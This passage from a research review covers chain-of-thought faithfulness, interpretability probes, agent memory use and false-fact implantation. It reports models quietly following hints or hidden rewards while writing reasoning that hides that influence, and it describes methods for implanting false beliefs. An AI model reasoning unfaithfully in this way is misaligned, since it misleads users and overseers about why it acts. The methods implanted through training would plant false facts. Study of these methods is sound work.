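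Acknowledgment also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites Cornish and Rogers's logic-puzzle study, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. Most knowledge that people add to prompts is meant to help, so acknowledgment rates for misleading hints may overstate how often models acknowledge such knowledge in ordinary use.

Before a model writes any reasoning, its activations may reveal whether it will use a hint. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who trained probes to predict whether a model would use a hint. Probes applied before the first word of reasoning did as well as a language model that read the whole chain of thought, and probes applied after the reasoning did better. This suggests that something in the initial activations already makes the hint's influence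 likely. But if models follow hints mainly on questions they find hard, the probes could be detecting difficulty rather than a decision to use the hint.

### Working backward from a suggested answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how a hint shaped a model's reasoning. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that involves multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and added that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model cannot compute this cosine directly, but it gave the value as 0.8, which leads to 4. With the angle in radians, the true value is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8, so checking the number would not have exposed the hint's influence.

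The researchers used an attribution graph, a map of which parts of a computation contributed to which others. To make it, they replaced the model's MLP layers with 30 million features, units that often respond to a recognizable concept. They ran this replacement model on the prompt, keeping the original model's attention patterns fixed and adding error terms for whatever the features didn't reproduce. They then traced each feature's influence on later ones and removed the weak links.

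In the graph for this problem, features for the user's suggested answer, 4, and for the upcoming multiplication by 5 led to a feature for "4 divided by 5 is 0.8". The model worked out which cosine value would produce that answer, then wrote the value down as if it had calculated the cosine.

A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked its account in the original model. Inhibiting the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 moved the response away from 0.8. When they changed the answer the user suggested, the model's reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the model computed the square root of 64 and reached the correct result whatever the user suggested.

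Changing the suggestion is the same kind of test as changing the refund limit, so on its own it shows only that the conclusion depended on the hint. The graph also shows how the hint led to the intermediate number, a step the chain of thought misrepresented.

The researchers estimate that such graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and their published examples are successes. They also had a clear guess about what they would find in this case, which an auditor often would not have. Most importantly for hints, the graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show what the model did with the user's 4 but not why the model attended to it.

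Lindsey and colleagues suggested looking for internal signs of unfaithful reasoning that hold across many prompts. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) attempts this with VERITAS, a method that tracks how information develops through the layers as the model writes each token, compares this with matched pairs of faithful and unfaithful chains, and trains a classifier on the result. The classifier depends on correct labels for those pairs, so the problem of choosing a judge remains.

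### Changing one step of the reasoning

In *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), the researchers edited single steps in a chain of thought to see whether later ones depended on them. They used GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on sums of two three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, its reasoning ends like this:

111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546

They might change the second 511 to 611 and check whether the model continued with 641 or still wrote 541. The model followed the edit 39.3 percent of the time on average across five kinds of step, with 256 problems for each. When they changed the final sum just before the model had to repeat it, the model copied the changed number about half the time and otherwise gave the original number.

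Kang and colleagues conclude that, at least half the time, the model had already determined its answer independently of the chain. But editing the final sum leaves "541 + 5" in the text, so the model could have recalculated 546 from that. Here again, either route alone would be enough to produce the answer.

The researchers then let the model continue freely after an edit and labeled 60 of the continuations by hand. In 73.3 percent, the model pointed out the error and corrected it. In 3.3 percent, it carried the error through to a wrong answer. In the remaining 23.3 percent, it reached the right answer without acknowledging the error, either by adding a step that made the wrong number look intentional or by ignoring it. When a language model labeled all 3,072 continuations, the figures were broadly similar.

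The high rate of corrections suggests that the edits changed the process they were meant to test. A model might normally rely on a written step but stop relying on it when the number looks wrong. Kang and colleagues tested this on the second addition, where the model ordinarily followed the edit 21.1 percent of the time. When they forced the model to use attention patterns recorded from unedited runs on other problems, it followed the edit 73.3 percent of the time. With patterns from other edited runs, it did so only 14.7 percent of the time, so forcing a pattern on the model doesn't by itself explain the increase.

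The written number therefore probably matters more in ordinary runs than the first experiment suggested. But the effect was usually weaker for other steps, and the model can sometimes add three-digit numbers without written steps. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut short or corrupted whole chains of thought and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks.

Removing the chain of thought is no more reliable as a test. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) evaluated a measure of how much a model's answer probabilities shift when the chain is missing. The shift was smaller in the model that an external criterion had identified as more faithful, although a larger shift should mean the model relied more on the chain. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) recommends causal checks such as activation patching before treating a chain of thought as an explanation. The attention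 experiment shows that these checks may need their own controls.

### Asking about a planted concept

Researchers can also ask a model directly what is influencing it. To test such reports, they plant a concept in the model's activations that does not appear in the text. Using this method, Lindsey (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the planted concept about 20 percent of the time. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

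1. They compute a steering vector for a concept, such as love or programming, by comparing prompts that mention it with neutral ones.
2. They add the vector in layers 21 to 42 while the model processes an opening message and a fixed reply. The model keeps a cache of information about these tokens, which its attention heads read later.
3. They remove the vector and ask whether the model detects an injected thought.
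4. They measure the probability that its next word is "yes".

The words of the conversation are the same with and without the planted concept, so the model can only detect it through the cached activations. At first, the probability of "yes" was 0.3 percent with a planted concept and 0.2 percent without one. The researchers then added to the prompt the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states. The probability rose to 39.9 percent with a planted concept, but only to 0.8 percent without one.

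Planting the concept barely changed the model's answers to questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater, so it did not make the model say "yes" to everything. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. But the model's answers to questions it often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points, and under some prompts they shifted more than its answers to the question about injected thoughts.

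The researchers also asked the model to pick the planted concept from a list of nine. With the explanatory document, its choices carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept, out of the 3.17 that perfect identification would give. With the best prompt, they carried 1.66 bits, and the model identified "programming" almost every time but never "cats" or "bread".

The logit lens showed a strong "yes" in layers 58 to 62 that weakened in the last few layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues infer that the model carries information that its answers leave out. But they accept Lederman and Mahowald's (2026) criticism that reading a concept from later activations shows only that the planted vector still has effects, not that the model recognizes it as planted. Singh and colleagues (2026) found that models could not reliably tell changes to their activations from matched changes to the text, which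 suggests that the models may detect only that something is unusual.

The prompt strongly affects these reports. Accuracy reached 84 percent on a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient when the prompt contained filler text. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent. A model that answers "no" when asked whether something influenced it might answer "yes" under a different prompt, even with the same internal state. These experiments planted vectors, so they do not show whether models can report the influence of an ordinary sentence.

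### Translating activations into text

A model's own report may be incomplete, so several groups have trained a second model to describe the first one's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents models that take activation vectors as input and answer questions about them in English. Researchers train these oracles on questions with known answers, such as which words came before a given token. They then test the oracles on unfamiliar tasks, such as finding a secret word that the first model has learned to hide.

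A test is better when the prompt leaves out the information the oracle has to report, because the oracle may otherwise guess it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports strong performance on a common benchmark task without access to the activations. It also found that descriptions often reflect the knowledge of the describing model rather than that of the model being described. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses a more specific check. The model being described completes a sentence that requires an unstated intermediate concept, and the tool has to name that concept. In the question about Nintendo's new country, the concept would be Toronto.

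A hint may still be present in the activations even if an oracle doesn't mention it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that miss particular concepts. Oracles can also give false reports. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a way to reduce these by sampling several answers and keeping only those that recur often enough.

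A question can also suggest its own answer. The method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by asking no specific question. One model turns an activation **h** into a short text, and another uses only that text to produce a reconstruction **ĥ**. The researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction as close as possible, and score it by

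variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖²) ÷ (average of ‖**h** − mean activation‖²)

Always guessing the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect result would score 1. The systems for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The two models could in principle do this with a private code that means nothing to people. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning. However, the texts often made false claims about the prompt, and this did not improve with training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims were also more reliable when they recurred at several nearby tokens. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, so translating an entire long chain of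 thought is impractical.

One of their tests is a hint experiment. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but almost always gave an even number with it. It never mentioned the reward when it had the formula, although the reward appeared in the translated activations.

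That translation shows only that the activations encoded the reward. To test whether the encoded reward affected the answer, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translated text, converted both versions back into activations, and added a scaled version of the difference at the token where the formula ended. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and adding a random vector had less effect. But the original behavior changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

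## Notes and past records given to an agent

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by choosing an action, such as clicking a link, reading the result, and choosing again. After the task, the agent's software can save a record of what happened and put it into the prompt for a later task. The model's weights stay fixed, so any improvement between tasks has to come from the prompt.

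The saved text is mainly of two kinds. Raw experience is a record of a past task, with its observations and actions in order. Condensed experience is a lesson drawn from such records, such as "look up the exact name before answering." In ReasoningBank, a system for web tasks, each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and up to five sentences of advice. The software gives the agent the three lessons that best match the new task. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent memory, describes a progression from keeping records, to correcting them, to extracting general rules from many of them.

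Anyone can open the file and read the lessons, which makes learning of this kind look more interpretable than training, but the file shows only what the agent could have used. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) reports that coding agents almost never consulted a filled memory store on their own initiative. People can also misjudge how a note affects an agent that does receive it. In a user study of a coding tool called *MemoSync* (2026), every participant could read the stored notes, but the gap between perceived and actual use was smallest among those who also saw which notes the agent selected and cited.

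### Removing and scrambling the text

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested whether agents depend on what their records and lessons say. They define experience faithfulness as the causal dependence of an agent's decisions on the experience it receives, and they count an agent as faithful if altering that experience significantly changes its behavior.

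They studied four systems:

- **ExpeL** collects records and lessons in advance and keeps them fixed during the test.
- **Dynamic Cheatsheet** updates its memory after each task, and supplies both past answers and reusable advice.
- **ReasoningBank** also updates its memory as it goes, but supplies only lessons.
- **G-Memory** gives records and lessons to a team of agents.

The nine test environments covered factual and scientific questions, mathematics, household tasks in a simulated home, and websites. The paper gives the number of models as 13 in its abstract but 10 in its description of the setup. It names 13, of which six are commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and seven are versions of Qwen3.

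Zhao and colleagues altered the text in five ways.

| Intervention | Raw records | Condensed lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Delete the steps but keep the heading | Delete the lessons but keep the heading |
| Shuffle | Put the steps in random order | – |
| Irrelevant | Substitute records of unrelated tasks | Substitute general remarks, such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" |
| Corrupt | – | Damage key parts of the text |
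| Filler | – | Substitute symbols such as "%$#&" |

They also ran each system with the whole section missing, including its heading.

When the prompt contained both records and lessons, the records affected success much more than the lessons did. With GPT-4o in ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet, removing the records lowered success on most tasks, while altering the lessons usually made little difference. In G-Memory, Qwen3-235B completed 78.4 percent of the 134 household tasks. Replacing the reference records with irrelevant ones lowered this to 47.8 percent, but replacing the lessons with symbols lowered it only to 77.6 percent, a difference of one task.

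The records might have overshadowed the lessons, so the researchers also tested ReasoningBank, which has no raw records. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lessons lowered success in all four groups of web tasks. But corrupting the lessons, or replacing them with irrelevant remarks or symbols, hardly lowered success and sometimes raised it slightly. Gemini 3 Pro and two Qwen3 models gave similar results.

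Zhao and colleagues conclude that the lessons help without the agent using their meaning, perhaps because the mere presence of a block of text improves its behavior. In ExpeL, the difference between records and lessons persisted across six Qwen3 models of different sizes, even though each model wrote its own lessons and the larger models should have written better ones.

### Gradients for each part of the prompt

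The researchers looked for the cause inside the model by dividing ExpeL's prompt into four segments and estimating each segment's influence with a method they call integrated gradients. The segments were the system instructions, the lessons, the raw records, and the current trajectory, which is what the agent has done so far on this task.

The method multiplies each attention weight by a gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the loss. The loss is higher when the model finds the output less probable. For head *h* in layer ℓ, prompt token *i* and output token *j*:

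score(*h*, ℓ, *i*, *j*) = attention from *j* to *i* × |gradient of the loss with respect to that attention|

If an output token gives a weight of 0.2 to a word in a lesson, and the gradient has a size of 0.5, that pair scores 0.1. The segment's score for that head is then

segment score(*h*, ℓ) = sum of score(*h*, ℓ, *i*, *j*) over all *i* in the segment and all *j* in the output ÷ number of tokens in the segment

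Summing over the heads and layers gives the segment's overall score. Despite its name, the formula uses the gradient at a single point instead of an integral. Standard integrated gradients averages the gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

In Qwen3-32B on the household tasks, the lessons scored low in every layer, the raw records had a moderate, steady score, and the current trajectory dominated the later layers. Smaller Qwen3 models showed the same pattern.

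These scores are weaker evidence than they appear. To save memory, the researchers replaced the formula above with the average length of the gradients of the loss with respect to each token's embedding (its starting vector), citing earlier work in which the two measures correlate. These gradients measure how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in a word, not how much the word contributed. The method as described also gives one value per token, while the plots show a value for each layer, so it is unclear exactly what the plots measure.

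When the researchers removed the lessons and left only the heading, that segment's score rose in the early and middle layers. The heading contained no advice, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the model is using advice. Averaging over the few remaining tokens might have caused the rise.

The timing of the measurement also favors the current trajectory, because the researchers computed the scores just before the agent's last action. Suppose a lesson led the agent to search the kitchen at step 2, where it found a mug. By the last step, the trajectory already records the mug, so the model can choose its action without the lesson. The score would attribute the mug's influence to the trajectory, although the lesson led the agent to find it. Scoring every action, and tracing influence through earlier text as CAGE does, would give a fairer comparison.

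### Three proposed causes

Zhao and colleagues propose three reasons why agents make little use of lessons: the lessons are often vague or unsuitable, the model relies more on its immediate context than on retrieved text, and the knowledge stored in its parameters is already enough for some tasks.

Their evidence about the quality of the lessons comes from web tasks in which ReasoningBank succeeded without lessons but failed with them. They sorted these failures into three kinds:

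- **Distraction:** The lesson draws the agent away from what the user asked for.
- **Reliance on incorrect assumptions:** The agent follows a lesson about page layout or workflow that doesn't fit the current page.
- **Premature conclusions:** The agent skips a check because the lesson suggests what it will find.

Distraction accounted for 61 to 87 percent of these failures in the two Qwen3 models, depending on the website. In Gemini 2.5 Flash it accounted for 19 to 45 percent, and half of the failures on map tasks were premature conclusions.

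In one example, a user asked how much refund to expect from an order canceled in 2022, including shipping. The agent recalled a lesson not to open an order's details when the total is visible. It skipped the details and reported $2,126.32, which counted as a failure. Without lessons, the agent opened an order's details and reported $365.42, which counted as a success.

That verdict looks wrong. Another example in the paper shows an order with the same number and total, dated May 2023, so it can't have been canceled in 2022. The researchers used a language model to label outcomes in ReasoningBank, and if those labels also determined which failures they analyzed, some of the failures may not be real. The example still shows a lesson changing what the agent did, because the agent cites the advice in its reasoning and then skips the page.

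This is in tension with the claim that agents neglect their lessons, because an agent distracted by a lesson has not ignored it. By the paper's definition, such an agent is faithful to its experience, even though the experience harmed its performance.

For the third cause, Zhao and colleagues tested ExpeL with Qwen3-32B on two sets of 100 questions that require several facts. With the records and lessons unaltered, it answered 62 percent of the first set and 48 percent of the second correctly. With any alteration to either, it scored between 62 and 65 percent on the first set and between 43 and 47 percent on the second. Chance could explain these differences, given the number of questions.

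Insensitivity is reasonable when a model can answer from memory. But the model failed about half the time on the second set, so its own knowledge was not enough. The past records may have lacked the facts needed for the new questions.

### What the success rate leaves out

Experience faithfulness is defined in terms of an agent's behavior, but the main experiments measure how often the agent succeeds. An agent could take a different route after every alteration and still succeed equally often. Gains on some tasks could also cancel losses on others, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with made-up words.

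The error analysis suggests that this happened. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on the shopping site, the three kinds of failure made up 45.2, 32.3 and 22.6 percent. The smallest counts that fit these percentages are 14, 10 and 7, so the lessons apparently turned success into failure on at least 31 of the 187 tasks. Yet the lessons raised the overall success rate, so they must have turned even more failures into successes, which means that more than a third of the tasks changed outcome.

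Some tasks would change outcome even if the same run were simply repeated. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, ran ReasoningBank three times on the same 187 shopping tasks with Gemini 3 Flash. It succeeded on 53.5 percent of them in at least one run, but on only 38.5 percent in all three. At that rate, two identical runs would disagree on about 19 tasks, far fewer than the 62 or more in the error analysis. The comparison is rough because the models and settings differed, but chance alone probably doesn't explain the changes. The error analysis doesn't include the same count for lessons made of symbols. If symbols changed as many outcomes as real lessons did, the meaning of the lessons would probably not be the reason.

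Hajimiri and colleagues also found reasons why real lessons might do no better than symbols. ReasoningBank uses a language model to judge whether each task succeeded, then writes lessons based on that judgment. On the shopping site, 52.9 percent of the tasks judged successful had failed. An agent that used such lessons exactly as intended might gain nothing from them on average.

Hajimiri and colleagues found that the agents referred to the lessons an average of 8 to 12 times per task, and they describe the lessons as "active policy hints." As with citations and hints, mentioning a lesson doesn't show that it influenced the agent. Hajimiri and colleagues also cast doubt on the benefit that Zhao and colleagues set out to explain. With both agents limited to ten steps, ReasoningBank did about as well as an agent without lessons on two websites and 4 to 5 percentage points worse on two others.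 But the two agents used different prompts and settings, so the lessons may not be responsible for the difference.

The alterations differ in strength. In the paper's example of a corrupted lesson, most of the advice is still readable, including the instruction to look up the exact name when search results conflict, so an agent could follow it almost as well as the original. Symbols and irrelevant remarks are better tests because they leave no advice to follow.

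An agent that imitates altered records could do worse than one with no records at all. In the printed example of an irrelevant record, the question is where someone's father was born, the searches are for two unrelated mathematicians, and the answer is "yes." A shuffled record begins with the verdict "Answer is CORRECT." A drop in performance caused by imitating such records would show that the agent follows its records, but it would overstate how much the original records had helped. This affects some of the largest drops, such as GPT-5.2's fall from 75.4 to 47.0 percent on household tasks when the researchers shuffled the records of the agents' own past work.

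A more direct test would compare two versions of the lesson that call for different actions. For the refund question, one version could advise opening the order's details and the other advise against it. If the agent's next click changed with the advice, the lesson's content caused the click, whether or not the task succeeded. Running this test in ReasoningBank with hundreds of lessons would show how often agents follow them.

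### Letting the agent ask for experience

In *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed up their earlier study by letting agents choose when to fetch experience. When the agent writes a marker in its reasoning, the software adds the relevant text. They list observability as one advantage, since anyone can see when the agent asked for experience.

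When the agent's request for past experience returned nothing, success rates fell by 1.3 to 8.0 percentage points in all 12 comparisons, which covered two models, two memory systems and three kinds of task. Half of these comparisons used ReasoningBank, so the content of lessons seems to matter, at least when the agent asks for it. Supplying experience at random moments was worse than returning nothing in 10 of the 12 comparisons, so text that arrives at the wrong time evidently affects the agent too.

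With G-Memory on an online shopping benchmark, Qwen3-32B requested experience an average of only 0.04 times per task, so it did so on at most about 4 percent of tasks. Its score still fell by 6.0 points when those requests returned nothing. The missing experience can't account for the whole drop, so variation between runs probably contributed. A separate run with the experience intact would show how large that variation is.

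Stronger models rarely made requests, and GPT-5.2 made almost none in ReasoningBank on any of the three kinds of task. A person could learn a lot about past tasks by reading its memory file, but not what shaped its decisions.

### Notes that contain what the agent lacks

An agent's dependence on its notes is clearer when the notes hold information it can't get elsewhere. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), Luo, Mao and colleagues, a different team from the survey's, trained a small Qwen3.5 model on tasks too long for its prompt. When the prompt filled up, the software cleared it, and the agent had to continue from files where it had recorded its goal, evidence and next step.

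The first time the software cleared the prompt, the researchers either blanked these files or replaced them with notes from a different task. Blanking them lowered average success by 14.1 percentage points, and replacing them lowered it by 11.5. The largest drop was in a shopping task where later purchases depended on earlier ones.

Unlike ReasoningBank's lessons, these notes described the task the agent was still working on. Training had also rewarded the agent for completing tasks with the help of its files. The result is therefore consistent with the finding about general lessons, but it shows that agents don't always ignore what they write down.

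Condensing a record can also remove details that a later task needs. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, stored the same web-page visits as raw text, as summaries and as structured records. They did not give the model that wrote the summaries the later question, so its summary of a project page might leave out the budget that the question asks about. Raw text helped more than either shorter form, even when the total prompt length was the same.

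This supports the first of the three causes that Zhao and colleagues propose, since a model can't use a detail that its notes omit. But it applies only to recalling facts. On two coding benchmarks, Yang and colleagues found that no form of memory, including raw text, had a measurable effect.

### When lessons help

On other tasks, lessons drawn from past attempts can be more useful than records of them. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) compares the two on four reasoning and planning tasks with the same number of attempts. Average accuracy was 51.8 percent with no memory, 60.6 percent with past attempts copied word for word, and 74.4 percent with strategies distilled from them. The comparison did not include scrambled strategies, so it does not show whether the strategies' meaning produced the gain.

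*Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) includes a control closer to Zhao and colleagues' control. The researchers retrieved short reasoning procedures for a new problem, then removed only the procedures and repeated the experiment. On a 2024 mathematics competition, the small model OpenThinker3-7B scored 75.8 percent with the procedures and 54.7 percent without them. In the other three comparisons, which used another model or a set of science questions, the procedures added only 0.9 to 3.1 points.

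The benefit of notes depends on what the agent would have done without them. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) tests skill files, written instructions that a coding agent loads for a certain kind of work. A file helped when it supplied a concrete procedure that the agent would otherwise have left out, and did harm when its templates overrode the task's instructions. The content affected the agent in both cases, but reading the file alone would not have shown whether it would help or harm.

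*VibeMemBench* (2026) compared real lessons with irrelevant text on 111 coding tasks. The researchers kept only tasks on which a lesson from the same code repository had already helped one model, then gave those lessons to five others. Success rose by 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points in four models and stayed the same in the fifth, but all five confidence intervals included zero. When four existing memory systems had to produce and select the lessons, 11 of 12 system-model combinations did no better than using no memory.

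For three of the models, the researchers also replaced the lessons with a passage of everyday sentences that had no software content. The irrelevant text lowered success by 0.7 to 3.4 points, and the real lessons did better than it by 3.1 to 5.2 points. In ReasoningBank, by contrast, irrelevant remarks did about as well as real lessons. The lessons in *VibeMemBench* were more specific, naming the cause of an earlier bug and how to fix it, and the researchers had selected them for usefulness.

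Lessons might affect how many steps an agent takes even when they don't affect its success rate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 67.1 percent of the tasks with or without lessons, but the lessons reduced its average number of steps from 50.3 to 47.6. The everyday sentences reduced it to 47.1, so the reduction can't be credited to what the lessons said.

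## The same knowledge supplied by prompt, by training and by editing activations

An agent's notes reach it only through the prompt. A developer could also train the model on the same information or edit its activations to represent it. All three methods can produce the same answer to a direct question, so researchers have looked for tests that distinguish a fact given in the prompt from one the model has learned. They have also proposed theories that treat prompting, training and steering as versions of one process.

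### Three ways to implant a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The facts ranged from plausible news events to blatant falsehoods, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, then tried three methods:

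- **System prompt:** Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the one that worked best.
- **Mechanistic editing:** They split the description into single claims and used AlphaEdit, which rewrites the weights that link a subject to an object, for example to replace 350°F with 450°F.
- **Synthetic document fine-tuning:** They trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that supported the fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

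They define belief depth as how closely the implanted fact behaves like knowledge from the model's original training, and they measured it in three ways.

The first was use in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, instead of answering questions about cakes. Prompting and fine-tuning usually worked, except on the most blatant falsehoods, while mechanistic editing mostly failed. In one case, the invented fact was that traders unconsciously favor prices based on the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to repair a trading algorithm, the prompted model and the fine-tuned model both cited the same nonexistent 2018 research.

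The second measure was whether the model kept the false fact when challenged. The researchers told the model that someone had fine-tuned it on something false, asked it to find errors in a text that asserted the fact, or had another model argue against the fact for four turns. The model often abandoned prompted facts but mostly kept fine-tuned ones, though it gave up blatant falsehoods more easily. Longer reasoning did not help it reject the fine-tuned facts either. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, the reasoning switched between the false fact and the true one in 10 percent of cases or fewer.

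The third measure was internal representation. The researchers trained probes to tell ordinary true statements from false ones, then checked whether the probes classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. The probes usually did, again except for the most blatant falsehoods, and the results were similar for prompting and fine-tuning.

### What a challenge tests

A prompted model, unlike a fine-tuned one, can attend to the text that supplied a fact, so it can treat the fact as something a person asserted. In one debate, the implanted fact was that Kansas voters had removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022, when they had actually kept them. The fine-tuned model defended this with further details, while the prompted model wrote that it had re-read "the original text" and eventually conceded that its account was problematic. The prompted model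 may have conceded because the fact never displaced what it had learned, or because it could find the source of the claim and discount it.

Slocum and colleagues also told a model to pretend that a fact was true. It gave the false answer to direct questions, but did poorly when told to scrutinize its reasoning. The same pattern appeared when the prompt simply stated the fact, so a model may treat such a statement partly as a request to pretend.

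Labels that weaken a claim in a prompt may do little in training. Shih and colleagues found that calling a claim in the prompt an unverified rumor greatly reduced its effect. Slocum and colleagues labeled every training document as synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false, but the fine-tuned model still adopted all but the blatant falsehoods. However, training on conversations in which the system prompt told the model to pretend did not implant the claims. The two studies used different models and tasks, but they suggest that a model can discount a source in its prompt and still absorb such a source's content during training.

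### Signs of truth and falsehood in the activations

It is unclear what the ordinary probes detect. The researchers trained them on answers to multiple-choice questions, where the true answer is usually also the one the model would choose. A probe that detected which answer the model would give would do equally well, and it would classify a prompted falsehood as true whenever the model was following its prompt.

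In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects they had not altered. They trained probes to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested each probe on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the falsehoods, whichever method had been used to implant them. Among the false facts implanted by fine-tuning, they missed all the invented events set after the model's training data ended and three of the five set before.

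The researchers point out that a model may still believe a claim that a probe can detect as implanted. They found that one such probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for things being normal or typical. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text did, so the probe may have detected a trace of the documents' style.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a different measure, the Jacobian lens. This version of the logit lens first translates a middle layer's activation into the format of the last layer. They applied it just after Qwen3-8B had processed a sentence in its system prompt, and counted how many of the ten top-ranked words at each layer were terms such as "false" or "mistaken."

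| Model | Sentence in the prompt | Average number of falsity words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True fact | 0.007 |
| Original | False fact | 0.534 |
| Fine-tuned on a false fact | The same false fact | 0.006 |
| Fine-tuned on a false fact | A different false fact | 0.324 |

Training removed the sign of falsehood for the fact it covered, but stating the fact in a prompt did not. This seems to conflict with the ordinary probes, which classified prompted facts as true. However, the prompts in the probe tests were written to persuade and were the best of 20, whereas Sutradhar and Roger gave a much smaller model a bare sentence. Also, one measurement was taken at the model's answer and the other just after the claim. Taking both measurements on the same prompts would show which difference matters.

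### Training a model to accept its prompt

A fact given in a prompt might behave like a learned one if the model were trained to treat it that way. Sutradhar and Roger placed each of thousands of invented facts in a special tag at the start of documents that assumed it was true, and trained one model on all the documents. They then put new facts in the tag.

A response counted as a success only if it followed the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source, even in the chain of thought. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.86 after training on 10,000 facts. The sign of falsehood also fell from 0.534 to 0.013, although the model had never seen these particular facts. So how a model handles a prompted fact depends on its training as well as on the text.

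After the new training, the model was also more likely to keep asserting the false fact when challenged. It still did so after two rebuttals in 47 percent of conversations, compared with 0.6 percent for the original model. But the researchers counted a conversation as resisting the challenge only if the model had also endorsed the fact in its first reply, and the first question asked whether the fact was accurate. The original model may have rejected many of the facts immediately, so the 0.6 percent figure doesn't measure how often it gave in to pressure.

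A further round of reinforcement learning raised the figure to 55 percent, but it rewarded the model for never naming the prompt as its source, so the absence of such citations is no longer good evidence of belief. Model size may also be an obstacle. Qwen3.6-27B followed about 90 percent of the new facts after training on at least 1,000, but in at most 20 percent of cases it did so without citing the prompt.

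Fine-tuning a model on a fact can also change the model in ways that putting the fact in the prompt does not. After fine-tuning on a single false fact, models gave invented things, such as an "Ondari River," an average probability of 0.343 of being real, up from 0.008. *What happens when you train models on false facts* similarly reports that true and false statements become harder to separate in the activations.

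### A prompt rewritten as a change of weights

Prompting and training differ in these tests, but they are mathematically related. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that a prompt's effect on an MLP layer equals that of a temporary change to the layer's weights.

Consider the last token of a prompt. Attention produces a vector at that position, and the MLP begins by multiplying it by a matrix **W**. Let **a** be the vector when the token stands alone, and **a** + Δ**a** the vector when the rest of the prompt comes before it. Leaving aside the residual connection, the MLP computes **W**(**a** + Δ**a**). Now delete the rest of the prompt and look for a change Δ**W** that gives the same result:

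(**W** + Δ**W**)**a** = **W**(**a** + Δ**a**)

Subtracting **Wa** from both sides leaves

Δ**W** **a** = **W**Δ**a**

Many matrices satisfy this. The one with the smallest sum of squared entries is

Δ**W** = (**W**Δ**a**)**a**ᵀ ÷ ‖**a**‖²

Multiplying the matrix by **a** confirms this, since **a**ᵀ**a** equals ‖**a**‖², which cancels the denominator and leaves **W**Δ**a**. The matrix has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single vector, here **a**ᵀ.

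Suppose **W** is the 2×2 identity matrix, **a** = (1, 0) and Δ**a** = (0, 1). With the full prompt, the layer computes (1, 1). In the formula, **W**Δ**a** is (0, 1) and ‖**a**‖² is 1, so Δ**W** has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). Adding it to the identity gives the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). The new matrix turns (1, 0) into (1, 1), which matches the output with the full prompt. It leaves (0, 1) unchanged because that vector is at right angles to **a**.

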